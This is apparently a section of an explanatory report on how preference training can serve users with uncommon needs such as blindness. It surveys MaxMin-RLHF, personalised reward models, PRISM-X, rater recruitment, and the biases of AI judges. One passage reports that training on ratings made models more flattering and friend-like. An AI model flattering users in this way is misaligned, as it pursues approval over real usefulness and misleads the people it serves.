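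A cautious developer can then rank answers by the bottom of their score range instead of the average. In a version that divides scores into categories, ranking by the lowest 1% reduced how often the harmful answer scored higher on jailbreak prompts from 32.1% to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

The same caution could lower the score of an answer that most raters like and a few can't use. But a group that supplies less than 1% of the ratings could fall below the cutoff and have no effect. A developer can use the spread to spot a possible problem for listeners, but it doesn't identify which users dislike the answer, so it doesn't help the assistant recognise a listener.

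### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, sort raters into groups using only their choices, then train one assistant to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. The procedure has three steps:

1. The developer decides how many groups to look for and starts with one reward model for each.
2. An algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats this until the groups settle.
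3. During training, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward, adjusts the assistant in that group's favour, and checks again.

In a small test, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for simulated raters, 80% of whom wanted positive reviews and 20% of whom wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was a fairly easy case because the two preferences are compatible. It is harder to satisfy both a reader who wants detail and a listener who wants brevity.

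A larger test used GPT-4 to simulate raters with differing preferences. When the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, a single reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, worse than guessing. Across three pairs of groups, an assistant trained with such a reward model beat the starting model in about 45% of comparisons by the minority's standards. MaxMin raised this to between 56% and 60%, and the majority did slightly better too. The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain because GPT-4 also judged the results and the test had only 50 questions.

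For constraints, the weak point may be sorting raters into groups. If a developer looks for two groups, the clearest split might be between people who like lists and people who don't. The few raters who can't see a green button would then be scattered across both groups.

### Learning a user's type from a few choices

A model could also infer what a new user needs from a handful of choices. In the invented example, 10% of users are listeners, so the odds that a new user is a listener start at 1 to 9. Listeners choose the short answer 90% of the time and readers 30% of the time, so each short choice triples those odds and each long choice divides them by seven. After two short choices the odds are even, and after four they are 9 to 1, a 90% chance.

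*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system that learns such types without anyone naming them. During training, one network takes several choices by the same person and compresses them into a short list of numbers, z. The reward model then scores each answer using both the prompt and z, and training fits those scores to people's choices with the usual Bradley-Terry formula.

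A new user answers between two and eight survey questions, and the network estimates z from the answers. The reward model uses that estimate from then on. The developer doesn't need to know the user's age or disability, but the training data must record which choices came from the same person.

In one test, half the simulated users preferred helpful answers and half preferred honest ones. A reward model based on Llama 2 predicted 76% of their choices when it used z, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 50% for one that returned a range of scores. With four types of user and a smaller model, the gap narrowed, with accuracies of 61% and 53%. The researchers had removed pairs of answers on which all the users agreed, so a single score for everyone had little chance of doing well.

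Different users' scores can be on very different scales. This caused problems when Poddar and colleagues trained simulated robots for several users at once, so they replaced each option's raw score with its estimated chance of beating the others. That put all users on the same scale but, like Borda count, it gives too little weight to strong needs.

More recent work addresses some of the practical problems. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) relies less on a user's inferred profile when the evidence about that user is weak. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tests adaptation on people whose choices were not in the training data. Movva and colleagues predicted individual raters' choices better by estimating how much weight each rater gave to particular features of an answer.

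*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) shows that leading reward models still struggle to pick the answer that better meets one user's needs when both answers are equally good in general.

Inferring users' needs from their choices also takes effort from them. At the pace of the listening experiment described earlier, four choices between spoken answers would take about nine minutes, while asking "Will you be reading this or listening to it?" takes a few seconds.

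### Offering people something different to choose

All these methods require that raters had a real choice. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested how often raters get one. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for help with writing or travel plans, and picked one of four answers to each.

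One of the four answers came from Llama with no special instructions. The researchers chose the other three to represent opposite ends of a value dimension and a balanced position between them. They focused their analysis on two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to individual autonomy ("self-expression").

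People's choices varied widely within every country. Zhang and colleagues also had 21 leading models answer the same requests in English and used an AI judge to place the answers on the two dimensions. All 21 landed almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner, which matched only 41% of human preference scores. The researchers calculated this figure by taking the models' lowest score on each dimension and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. It therefore measures how many people share the models' corner, not how often people would choose the models' answers.

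Sampling the same model repeatedly rarely produced the missing kinds of answer. On average, 15% of four-answer sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one. Making the choice of words more random did not reliably help.

As a remedy, the researchers asked one model for four answers at once and instructed it to "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets containing a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share containing a survival-oriented one rose to 53%.

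The researchers then tested whether models could learn from these sets. An AI judge picked the answer that best fitted a given value, and they trained models on its choices. They used direct preference optimisation to train a large Llama model towards traditional values. The trained model beat the original 50% of the time using ordinary samples from one model, 53% using answers from 21 models, and 82% using the deliberately varied answers. Most other combinations of value and training method also improved, although showing a small model examples of survival-oriented answers did not work.

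The team used this approach to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters, who were separate from the survey's 15,000 participants. The median rater made 67 comparisons, enough to look for patterns in one person's choices. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and raters explained 44% of the choices in writing. The approach widens the choice of answers, but it doesn't make the rating tool easier to use. Raters over 55 had so much difficulty with the tool that they needed help by live video call, and their work was often late or incomplete.

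Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they showed the benefit only for these value dimensions. To make a similar case for constraints, researchers would first have to count how often ordinary sets of four answers include one that works without sight, on a small screen or on an irregular income. They would then have to check that asking for such answers produces correct ones, because a model might invent a keyboard shortcut, and an answer based on traditional values can't be wrong in that way.

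People with the constraint would also have to try the answers, because an AI judge can recognise a religious tone more easily than it can tell whether a blind person would find the menu. Finally, a model trained on their choices would have to help other people with the same constraint finish real tasks, without making things much worse for everyone else.

### Personalisation with real users

Researchers often test personalisation on simulated users. *PRISM-X* tested it on real people by inviting PRISM participants back in 2025, two years after they had rated answers. Each person spoke to four models without knowing which was which:

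| Model | Chosen as best first reply |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings and adapted to the user's own | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% |
| No extra training or profile | 22.0% |
| No extra training, but given a profile of the user | 17.7% |

Most of the benefit came from training on a diverse group's ratings. Adapting to the individual added only about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Steering could still help a few people a lot, even if the average gain is small. If 2% of users gained 30 points each because an answer became usable, the average would rise by just 0.6 points. PRISM's original answers were also limited to about 50 words, so raters had little chance to show that long answers were a problem.

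The profiles contained demographic details and, for some participants, a summary of their past preferences. Models given a profile ranked lower, largely because they wrote shorter answers. Their first replies averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 without a profile. After the researchers accounted for length, the difference in rankings was no longer statistically significant. Some listeners might have preferred the shorter replies.

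Training on ratings also made the models more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, and participants rewarded both traits. A system that learns from a user's ratings could therefore become more agreeable without becoming easier to use.

### What steering costs the user

Steering requires information that the user may not want to give. Participants in *PRISM-X* were much more comfortable with methods that relied on what they deliberately told the system (74 out of 100) than with methods that inferred things about them (53). They liked inference from psychological characteristics or bodily responses least. Chat history fell in between, because people found it useful but felt it gave them less control.

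Those questions were about personalisation in general, and information about a disability is more sensitive than a preference for short answers. Developers could ask users what they need instead of asking for a diagnosis. Saying "I'll be listening to the answer" reveals less than saying "I'm blind", and it also applies to someone who is driving or reads slowly. Knowing the need isn't always enough, though, since a screen reader user may want lists that a driver doesn't.

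A label can also lead a model to stereotype users. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can obscure differences among the people they describe. A model told only that a user is blind might shorten every answer, even though some blind people want more detail and their needs vary with the task.

Ordinary tests could miss a model's errors about what each group prefers. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of the first group and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second would still match the overall average of 50%. Developers therefore have to check each group separately.

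Saved information can also go out of date. In *PRISM-X*, 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they had written down two years earlier still applied, but constraints can change within a day. The same person may read on a laptop in the morning, listen on a bus in the afternoon and be too tired for a long answer by evening.

Settings avoid guesswork, but they help only people who find them. In the invented example, suppose 28% of listeners turn on a setting for short answers and the rest get the pooled default. Listeners then gain about 0.61 on average, the same as under the policy that protects the worse-off group, and readers lose nothing. But only those 28% benefit, and they are probably the listeners most confident with technology. The others still get the long answer almost every time.

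### Asking the user or improving the default

A direct question would reach more people than a hidden setting. In the example, knowing who is asking raises the average benefit from 0.76 to 0.98 per answer. The question is worth asking if the annoyance it causes is less than 0.22 per user, or 2.2 if the assistant saves the reply and uses it for ten answers. Readers bear most of that annoyance and gain almost nothing, which is a good reason to ask only once, keep the question short, and make the reply easy to change.

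An app doesn't always need to ask users about their needs. If it is reading replies aloud, it can detect that and shorten them. Asking is more useful for facts the app can't detect, such as irregular pay, when the user's answer would change the advice.

Better defaults help people who never disclose anything. A response could answer the question in its first sentence and put the detail under a heading, so that listeners can stop early and readers can continue. Suppose this format gave readers a benefit of 0.7 and listeners a benefit of 1.8. Both groups would do better than under the 72% policy, and the average benefit would be 0.81, higher than under pooled training.

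This is possible because the layered answer is a third option, while the earlier policies could only give each group one of two unsatisfactory answers. It might still lose a vote, since readers make up 90% of the raters and slightly prefer the original long answer. A developer would have to test the layered answer with listeners too, and analyze their choices separately, to find out that it was the better default.

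## Whom should developers recruit, and can AI stand in for them?

A developer who wants listeners to test an answer has to decide which listeners to recruit and how much their verdict should count. Both decisions depend on the role raters are meant to play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possible roles, called extension, evidence and authority.

### What is a rater for?

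Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time to judge themselves. A good rater predicts what the designers would say. Coyne classes InstructGPT as an example because OpenAI wrote that it was aligning the system to its own researchers' preferences.

Under the evidence model, raters give designers information the designers lack, such as whether a medicine's dose is correct or what a community finds offensive. Under the authority model, raters have a say because of who they are. A random, representative group acts as a "mini-legislature", and the developer agrees to act on its decisions.

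Each role gives a different answer about who belongs in the pool, and about what to do when a blind rater rejects the green-button answer:

| Role | Who belongs in the pool | What to do about the rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Overrule it if the designers disagree |
| Evidence about facts | People in a position to know | Check whether blind users can follow the instruction |
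| Evidence about a community's preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Count it towards the estimate |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Count it as a vote and accept the group's decision |

Coyne thinks a company's ownership of its AI model is a fairly strong reason to use the extension model for style and helpfulness. He also says worries about an unrepresentative pool of raters are misplaced under the extension model. Together, these points seem to let a developer leave out disabled raters.

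But Coyne also argues that helpfulness combines several qualities, and that developers should split up the rating task and choose the raters' role for each part. A company can reasonably decide whether its assistant sounds excited or neutral. Whether someone can find a button without seeing it is a fact, so the evidence model fits better. Even designers who only want raters to extend their own judgement will need screen reader users among those raters if they want blind people to be able to use the product.

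Coyne recommends a diverse pool over a proportional one for facts about harm. He draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position can give them knowledge that outsiders lack. By the same reasoning, a pool needs people who would notice each obstacle, whether they are 2% of users or 20%. A developer who then drops these people for disagreeing with the researchers loses the knowledge it recruited them for.

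### How many people does it take?

Random recruitment is a slow way to find people with an uncommon constraint. In the survey of Mechanical Turk workers described earlier, 25 of 1,097 people (2.3%) had difficulty seeing. At that rate, a developer would need about 4,400 random recruits to find 100 of them.

Even 100 people give only a rough estimate. If a share p of a random sample of n people prefers answer A, the 95% margin of error is about:

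1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 people split evenly, this is 9.8 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Halving the margin takes four times as many people:

| Raters with difficulty seeing | Margin of error | Random recruits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | About 20 points | About 1,100 |
| 100 | About 10 points | About 4,400 |
| 400 | About 5 points | About 17,600 |

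Some questions can be answered with far fewer people. Suppose ten randomly chosen blind raters all reject the green-button answer. If only 69% of blind people would reject it, all ten raters would do so about 2.5% of the time, so the true share is probably higher.

A panel can reveal problems even when it is too small to measure them. If an obstacle affects one in ten screen reader users, a random panel of 22 of them has a 90% chance of including at least one person it affects.

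Developers can also oversample, or recruit more people from a small group than a random sample would be expected to include. For example, a pool of 1,000 might include 100 people who have difficulty seeing, instead of the expected 23. To estimate what the whole population prefers, the developer gives each person a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. The weight is 0.23 for people with difficulty seeing (0.023/0.10) and about 1.09 for everyone else (0.977/0.90).

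The overall estimate loses little precision, since the weighted pool gives about the same precision as 938 equally weighted people. But the weights bring the group's share of the vote back to 2.3%, and a proportional pool may not change the trained model at all. The benefit comes from looking at the group's results separately before combining them with everyone else's.

Weights can't fix a sample of the wrong people either. If all 100 came from a forum for technology enthusiasts, they would still be unusually skilled after reweighting.

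### Separate panels and juries

Developers can also give each group its own panel and keep the results separate. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) did this in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* with three pools of US raters, one identifying as African American, one as LGBTQ and one as neither. Five people from each pool judged each of 25,500 news comments.

An outside company recruited the raters and gave them a screening test. Goyal and colleagues left out ambiguous questions about either identity group, to avoid imposing their own answers. A developer could likewise leave out questions whose answers depend on a disability.

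The average differences were small. The third pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were about 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and not significantly different from the African American pool's. Disagreements went in both directions, so they partly cancelled out in the averages. For 12.4% of comments, the African American pool's average toxicity score differed from the third pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale.

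With only five raters per pool, some of these gaps would occur by chance. Still, 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of those the pools rated the same on average. This suggests that specialised panels are most useful for material related to their members' experience. For user constraints, a developer could send the instructions and forms to a panel of screen reader users and the poems to the general pool.

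*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets developers choose the mix of raters after collecting the data. Its software learns to predict how each person in a dataset would label a new comment. The developer specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, such as six men and six women. The software then draws matching people from the dataset, predicts their votes and repeats this with new juries.

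On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the predictions for individuals were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gave one answer for everyone. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given people's groups but not their identities was off by 0.81. Much of the improvement therefore came from information about individuals.

Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. Those juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original dataset implied, and they changed 14% of the software's decisions.

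The jury can vary with the question, so a developer could include more screen reader users when an answer explains how to use a website. The software can also find the smallest change in membership that would reverse a verdict. However, it can include only people like those already in the dataset, and it predicts their votes without asking them. A developer who chooses and can replace the jurors keeps most of the power, although Coyne classes jury learning as an authority model.

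### Three projects with disabled people

In three studies published in 2026, researchers tried to build disabled people's judgement into AI data. The studies show what recruitment can involve, though none of them concerns general chatbot helpfulness.

For *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), 110 disabled people read short stories that GPT-4o had written about characters who shared their disability. Participants marked phrases they considered ableist (prejudiced against disabled people), explained the problem and suggested a correction.

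The survey paid $4.50 for 15 minutes, or $18 an hour. It took about 18 minutes on average, which lowers the rate to $15 an hour, but people who needed up to five more minutes could receive a bonus of up to $4. Users of assistive technology, such as blind participants, received this bonus more often.

Participants often disagreed with others who had the same type of disability. Their agreement on individual sentences ranged from 0.18 to 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All the participants had a degree and some training in diversity or disability, so a broader group might have disagreed more.

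Smith and colleagues then combined the answers into one set of comments per story and asked just over 100 other disabled people to compare these with GPT-4o's comments. Readers agreed with both about equally, at 72.3% on average. Overall, 43.9% preferred the AI's comments, 23.4% preferred the human ones, and the rest had no preference.

This is good evidence that AI can explain ableism in a way many disabled people like, but weaker evidence that it can replace their judgement. GPT-4o drafted the combined human comments from participants' answers, and researchers edited them, keeping conflicting views. Readers were therefore comparing AI comments in one consistent style with human comments that combined different people's answers. They valued the AI's clear style and the emotional depth of the human comments.

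A project on stuttering looked at the instructions that annotators follow. It started with Sep-28k, a large collection of three-second speech clips that trained annotators had labelled for signs of stuttering. Two researchers who stutter later rechecked 2,621 clips and changed the labels on more than a quarter of them.

Most of the changes removed labels. Annotators had often marked ordinary speech, such as a long "um" from someone thinking, as stuttering. For drawn-out sounds, the recheck removed the label from 288 clips and added it to 35.

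For *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, Tang, Li and Wu (2026) worked with eight people, seven of whom stutter, to write better annotation guidelines. Two AI professionals who stutter helped identify the problems and design the new guidelines. Two speech-language pathologists tested the guidelines, and four people reviewed annotations of their own speech. Participants who stutter listened for cues that the old guidelines had missed, such as strain in the voice or a change in breathing.

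Even people with long experience still counted repeated sounds differently and disagreed about whether a sound was unusually long. One participant, who had trained annotators, thought that complete agreement was impossible even for fluent speech. The recheck of Sep-28k isn't an independent answer key either, since one of the two researchers who did it co-wrote the new paper and the other took part in the project.

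The third project trained AI models to score images the way a particular community would. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes work with a Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments and two organisations for people with dwarfism, one in Kenya and one in the US. Each organisation signed a contract that included financial support for three to four months' work.

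Each organisation first collected 400 photographs showing how its members wanted to be represented. A community lead then rated about 300 AI-generated images from 1 to 5. The researchers had originally asked leads to compare images, but leads found many of the comparisons difficult. They couldn't consistently say whether an image that made a disabled person look childish was worse than one that left out the disability. Raters comparing two unusable chatbot answers might have the same trouble.

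The researchers used Coyne's authority model, but with one rater instead of a random group. They argue that the leads earned their authority by building agreement. The Kenyan vision organisation, for example, held a workshop with 16 people and consulted more than 50. Building agreement may be a better basis for speaking for a community than simply belonging to it, but members who disagreed with the lead had no ratings of their own.

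On new images, the trained scorers' rankings correlated with the leads' at 0.22 for the vision organisation, 0.35 for the Kenyan dwarfism organisation and 0.50 for the US one. Without this training, the same AI model's correlations were between −0.06 and 0. The best standard image measure had correlations of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.34, in the same order, and the trained scorers' advantage over it was too small to rule out chance.

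The scorers were more clearly useful as filters. The untrained model let through 95–100% of the images that leads had rated poor, while the trained scorers let through 20–50%. The trained scorers also rejected some good images, letting through 69–90% of the good ones.

### Practical limits

Hiring law limits how developers can choose raters. In the US, employers generally can't ask applicants about a disability before offering them a job. Developers could ask for daily experience with a screen reader, which is a requirement tied to the work. The answer may still reveal a disability, though, so they would need legal advice. The 2026 projects avoided ordinary hiring by recruiting research participants or signing contracts with organisations.

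Recording a disability also creates risks for the rater. Kamikubo, Wang and colleagues warn in *Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets* (2022) that disclosure can let others identify people and discriminate against them in healthcare or employment. Someone could also detect disabilities using data that was collected to reduce bias. Removing names may not keep raters anonymous. In a pool of 1,000 that includes 23 people with difficulty seeing, an age band and a country could easily identify one of them.

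Goyal and colleagues reduced this risk by having the outside company keep the raters' details and return only coded ratings. A developer could do the same and record needs instead of diagnoses.

Developers also have to fix the inaccessible rating tools described earlier and pay for the time the work takes. Paying 100 people $20 an hour for an hour's rating costs $2,000, or $4,000 if they need twice as long, and either sum is small for a large company.

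Recruiting more people with the same disability doesn't guarantee variety. Kamikubo and colleagues describe a simulation in which models for self-driving vehicles ran over someone who moved backwards in a wheelchair. Adding more examples of wheelchair users made the models fail with greater confidence, perhaps because moving backwards was still rare. Likewise, 50 expert screen reader users could all approve a keyboard shortcut that someone who has recently lost their sight would struggle to use.

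Kamikubo and colleagues also reviewed 190 datasets from disabled and older people. Men and boys outnumbered women and girls overall, and women and girls were underrepresented in the autism datasets. A developer who reuses such data could include disabled people but still miss many disabled women and girls.

Even a varied panel can be a token one if its findings change nothing. Coyne warns that a developer may claim to defer to raters while keeping control, making the raters appear to share responsibility for any harm. One safeguard is to decide beforehand what to do if the panel rejects an answer that everyone else likes. The developer could promise to fix the answer or to publish its reason for keeping it.

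### AI judges

AI judges are much cheaper than people and don't need an accessible rating tool. But a judge whose ratings match people's on average may match some groups' ratings better than others'.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models with 971 people who had rated how polite, intimate or offensive various texts were. The study compared how each group's ratings were spread over a five-point scale, not just their averages. The models' ratings best matched those of White and college-educated people.

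Models trained to follow instructions predicted ratings that were, on average, closer to White raters' than to Black raters'. The average gap was 0.047 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to moving an extra 19% of the predicted ratings by one point to match Black raters. The gap was about twice as large in base models, which lack that training.

The researchers then told the models to answer as a member of a particular group. On average, this had little effect on instruction-tuned models, because it moved their predictions closer to majority groups and further from minority groups. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, and combining two characteristics made it worse.

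In one example, four women rated how offensive they found an online comment about men telling women what to do with their bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When told to answer as a woman, a large Llama model gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%. Four people are too few to represent women, but the example shows how a model can strongly favor one answer when members of the group disagree.

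The characteristics tested did not include disability, and judging offensiveness is different from judging whether an instruction is usable. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading commercial models.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a way to check whether an AI judge can replace human annotators. On the chatbot safety ratings in DICES, four AI judges passed when compared with the whole pool of raters, but only one of them passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed for Latinx raters, and one of those three also failed for two other groups.

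These failures were narrow. A judge with a 95% chance of passing each of the 13 tests would pass them all only about half the time if the tests were independent. The result is a good reason to test each group, but weaker evidence that these judges serve Latinx users badly.

Developers should also report accuracy separately on prompts where a user's constraint matters, because a high overall score can hide failures on a small share of prompts.

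The image project suggests a more promising use for AI judges, since about 300 ratings were enough to turn an unhelpful model into a useful filter. AI can therefore apply a small group's judgement to far more material than its members could rate, as long as someone collects some of their ratings first.

### Pretending to be a disabled user

A developer could also tell a model to play a blind user and ask which answer it prefers. Simulated users are available at any hour and may suggest problems that a design team missed, but they can also repeat stereotypes. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) lists other known faults, including giving overly similar responses, agreeing too readily and failing to keep a consistent character.

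It also examines confounding, where something other than the intended change could explain a result. If a researcher adds "blind" to a description, the model might also treat the person as older or less confident with technology. The researcher then couldn't tell how much of any change in the model's preferences was due to blindness alone.

A simulated user also can't discover by experience that a button has no label. A program that operates a website through a real screen reader could detect the missing label, but it wouldn't show how tiring or confusing the task would be for a person.

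*NeuroDivSim* (2026), a tool for designers, takes a more modest approach. Its AI models how someone might use an interface, and designers can see and edit the model's assumptions. The tool isn't presented as speaking as a neurodivergent person, someone whose mind works differently from what is considered typical, such as an autistic person. The paper also cites research on exercises in which people briefly imitate a disability. These exercises can make participants think disabled people are less capable.

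People without the disability are imperfect stand-ins too. Aljedaani and Mollik found that many studies of AI and web accessibility used the researchers themselves, students or developers in place of the intended users. In *Generating Contextually-Relevant Navigation Instructions for Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), blind and low-vision participants rated the instructions as less useful than sighted participants did. The study was small, but a developer who asked only sighted people would have overestimated how useful the instructions were to their intended users.

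Kim and colleagues combined the two approaches. They used what they had learned from blind and low-vision people to produce new street-scene descriptions, which sighted people then rated. The raters' overall scores correlated at 0.85 with their scores for whether a description gave enough information, so the overall scores depended heavily on what sighted people thought a blind pedestrian would need to know.

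### Written principles

Written principles, like the rubrics described earlier, can cover some constraints without recruiting a new panel each time. Once someone has identified the need, a rule such as "give the name of every button, not just its colour" is easy to apply to millions of answers.

Principles reflect the assumptions of whoever writes them. In Coyne's view, when a company writes the principles and an AI model applies them, the principles extend the designers' judgement, while the model's training data supply evidence about what the words mean. If a principle requires only "clear instructions", the model may therefore apply an idea of clarity that it learned mostly from text written for sighted readers.

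Developers can let other people write the principles. Coyne describes projects in which a representative group chooses them or an AI model infers them from people's ratings. But a group representative of the public might include only one or two people with difficulty seeing, and a model can't infer a need from ratings by people who don't have it. Bringing in people with direct experience when writing the rules, as the stuttering project did, is better suited to needs that few people share.

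Those people also need to check how the rules work in practice. *NeuroDivSim* cites evidence that judgements based on accessibility guidelines may not match the problems disabled users experience. An answer could satisfy the rule about naming buttons by inventing a name. A judge that checked only the text would pass it, but a blind user who searched for the button would find the mistake.
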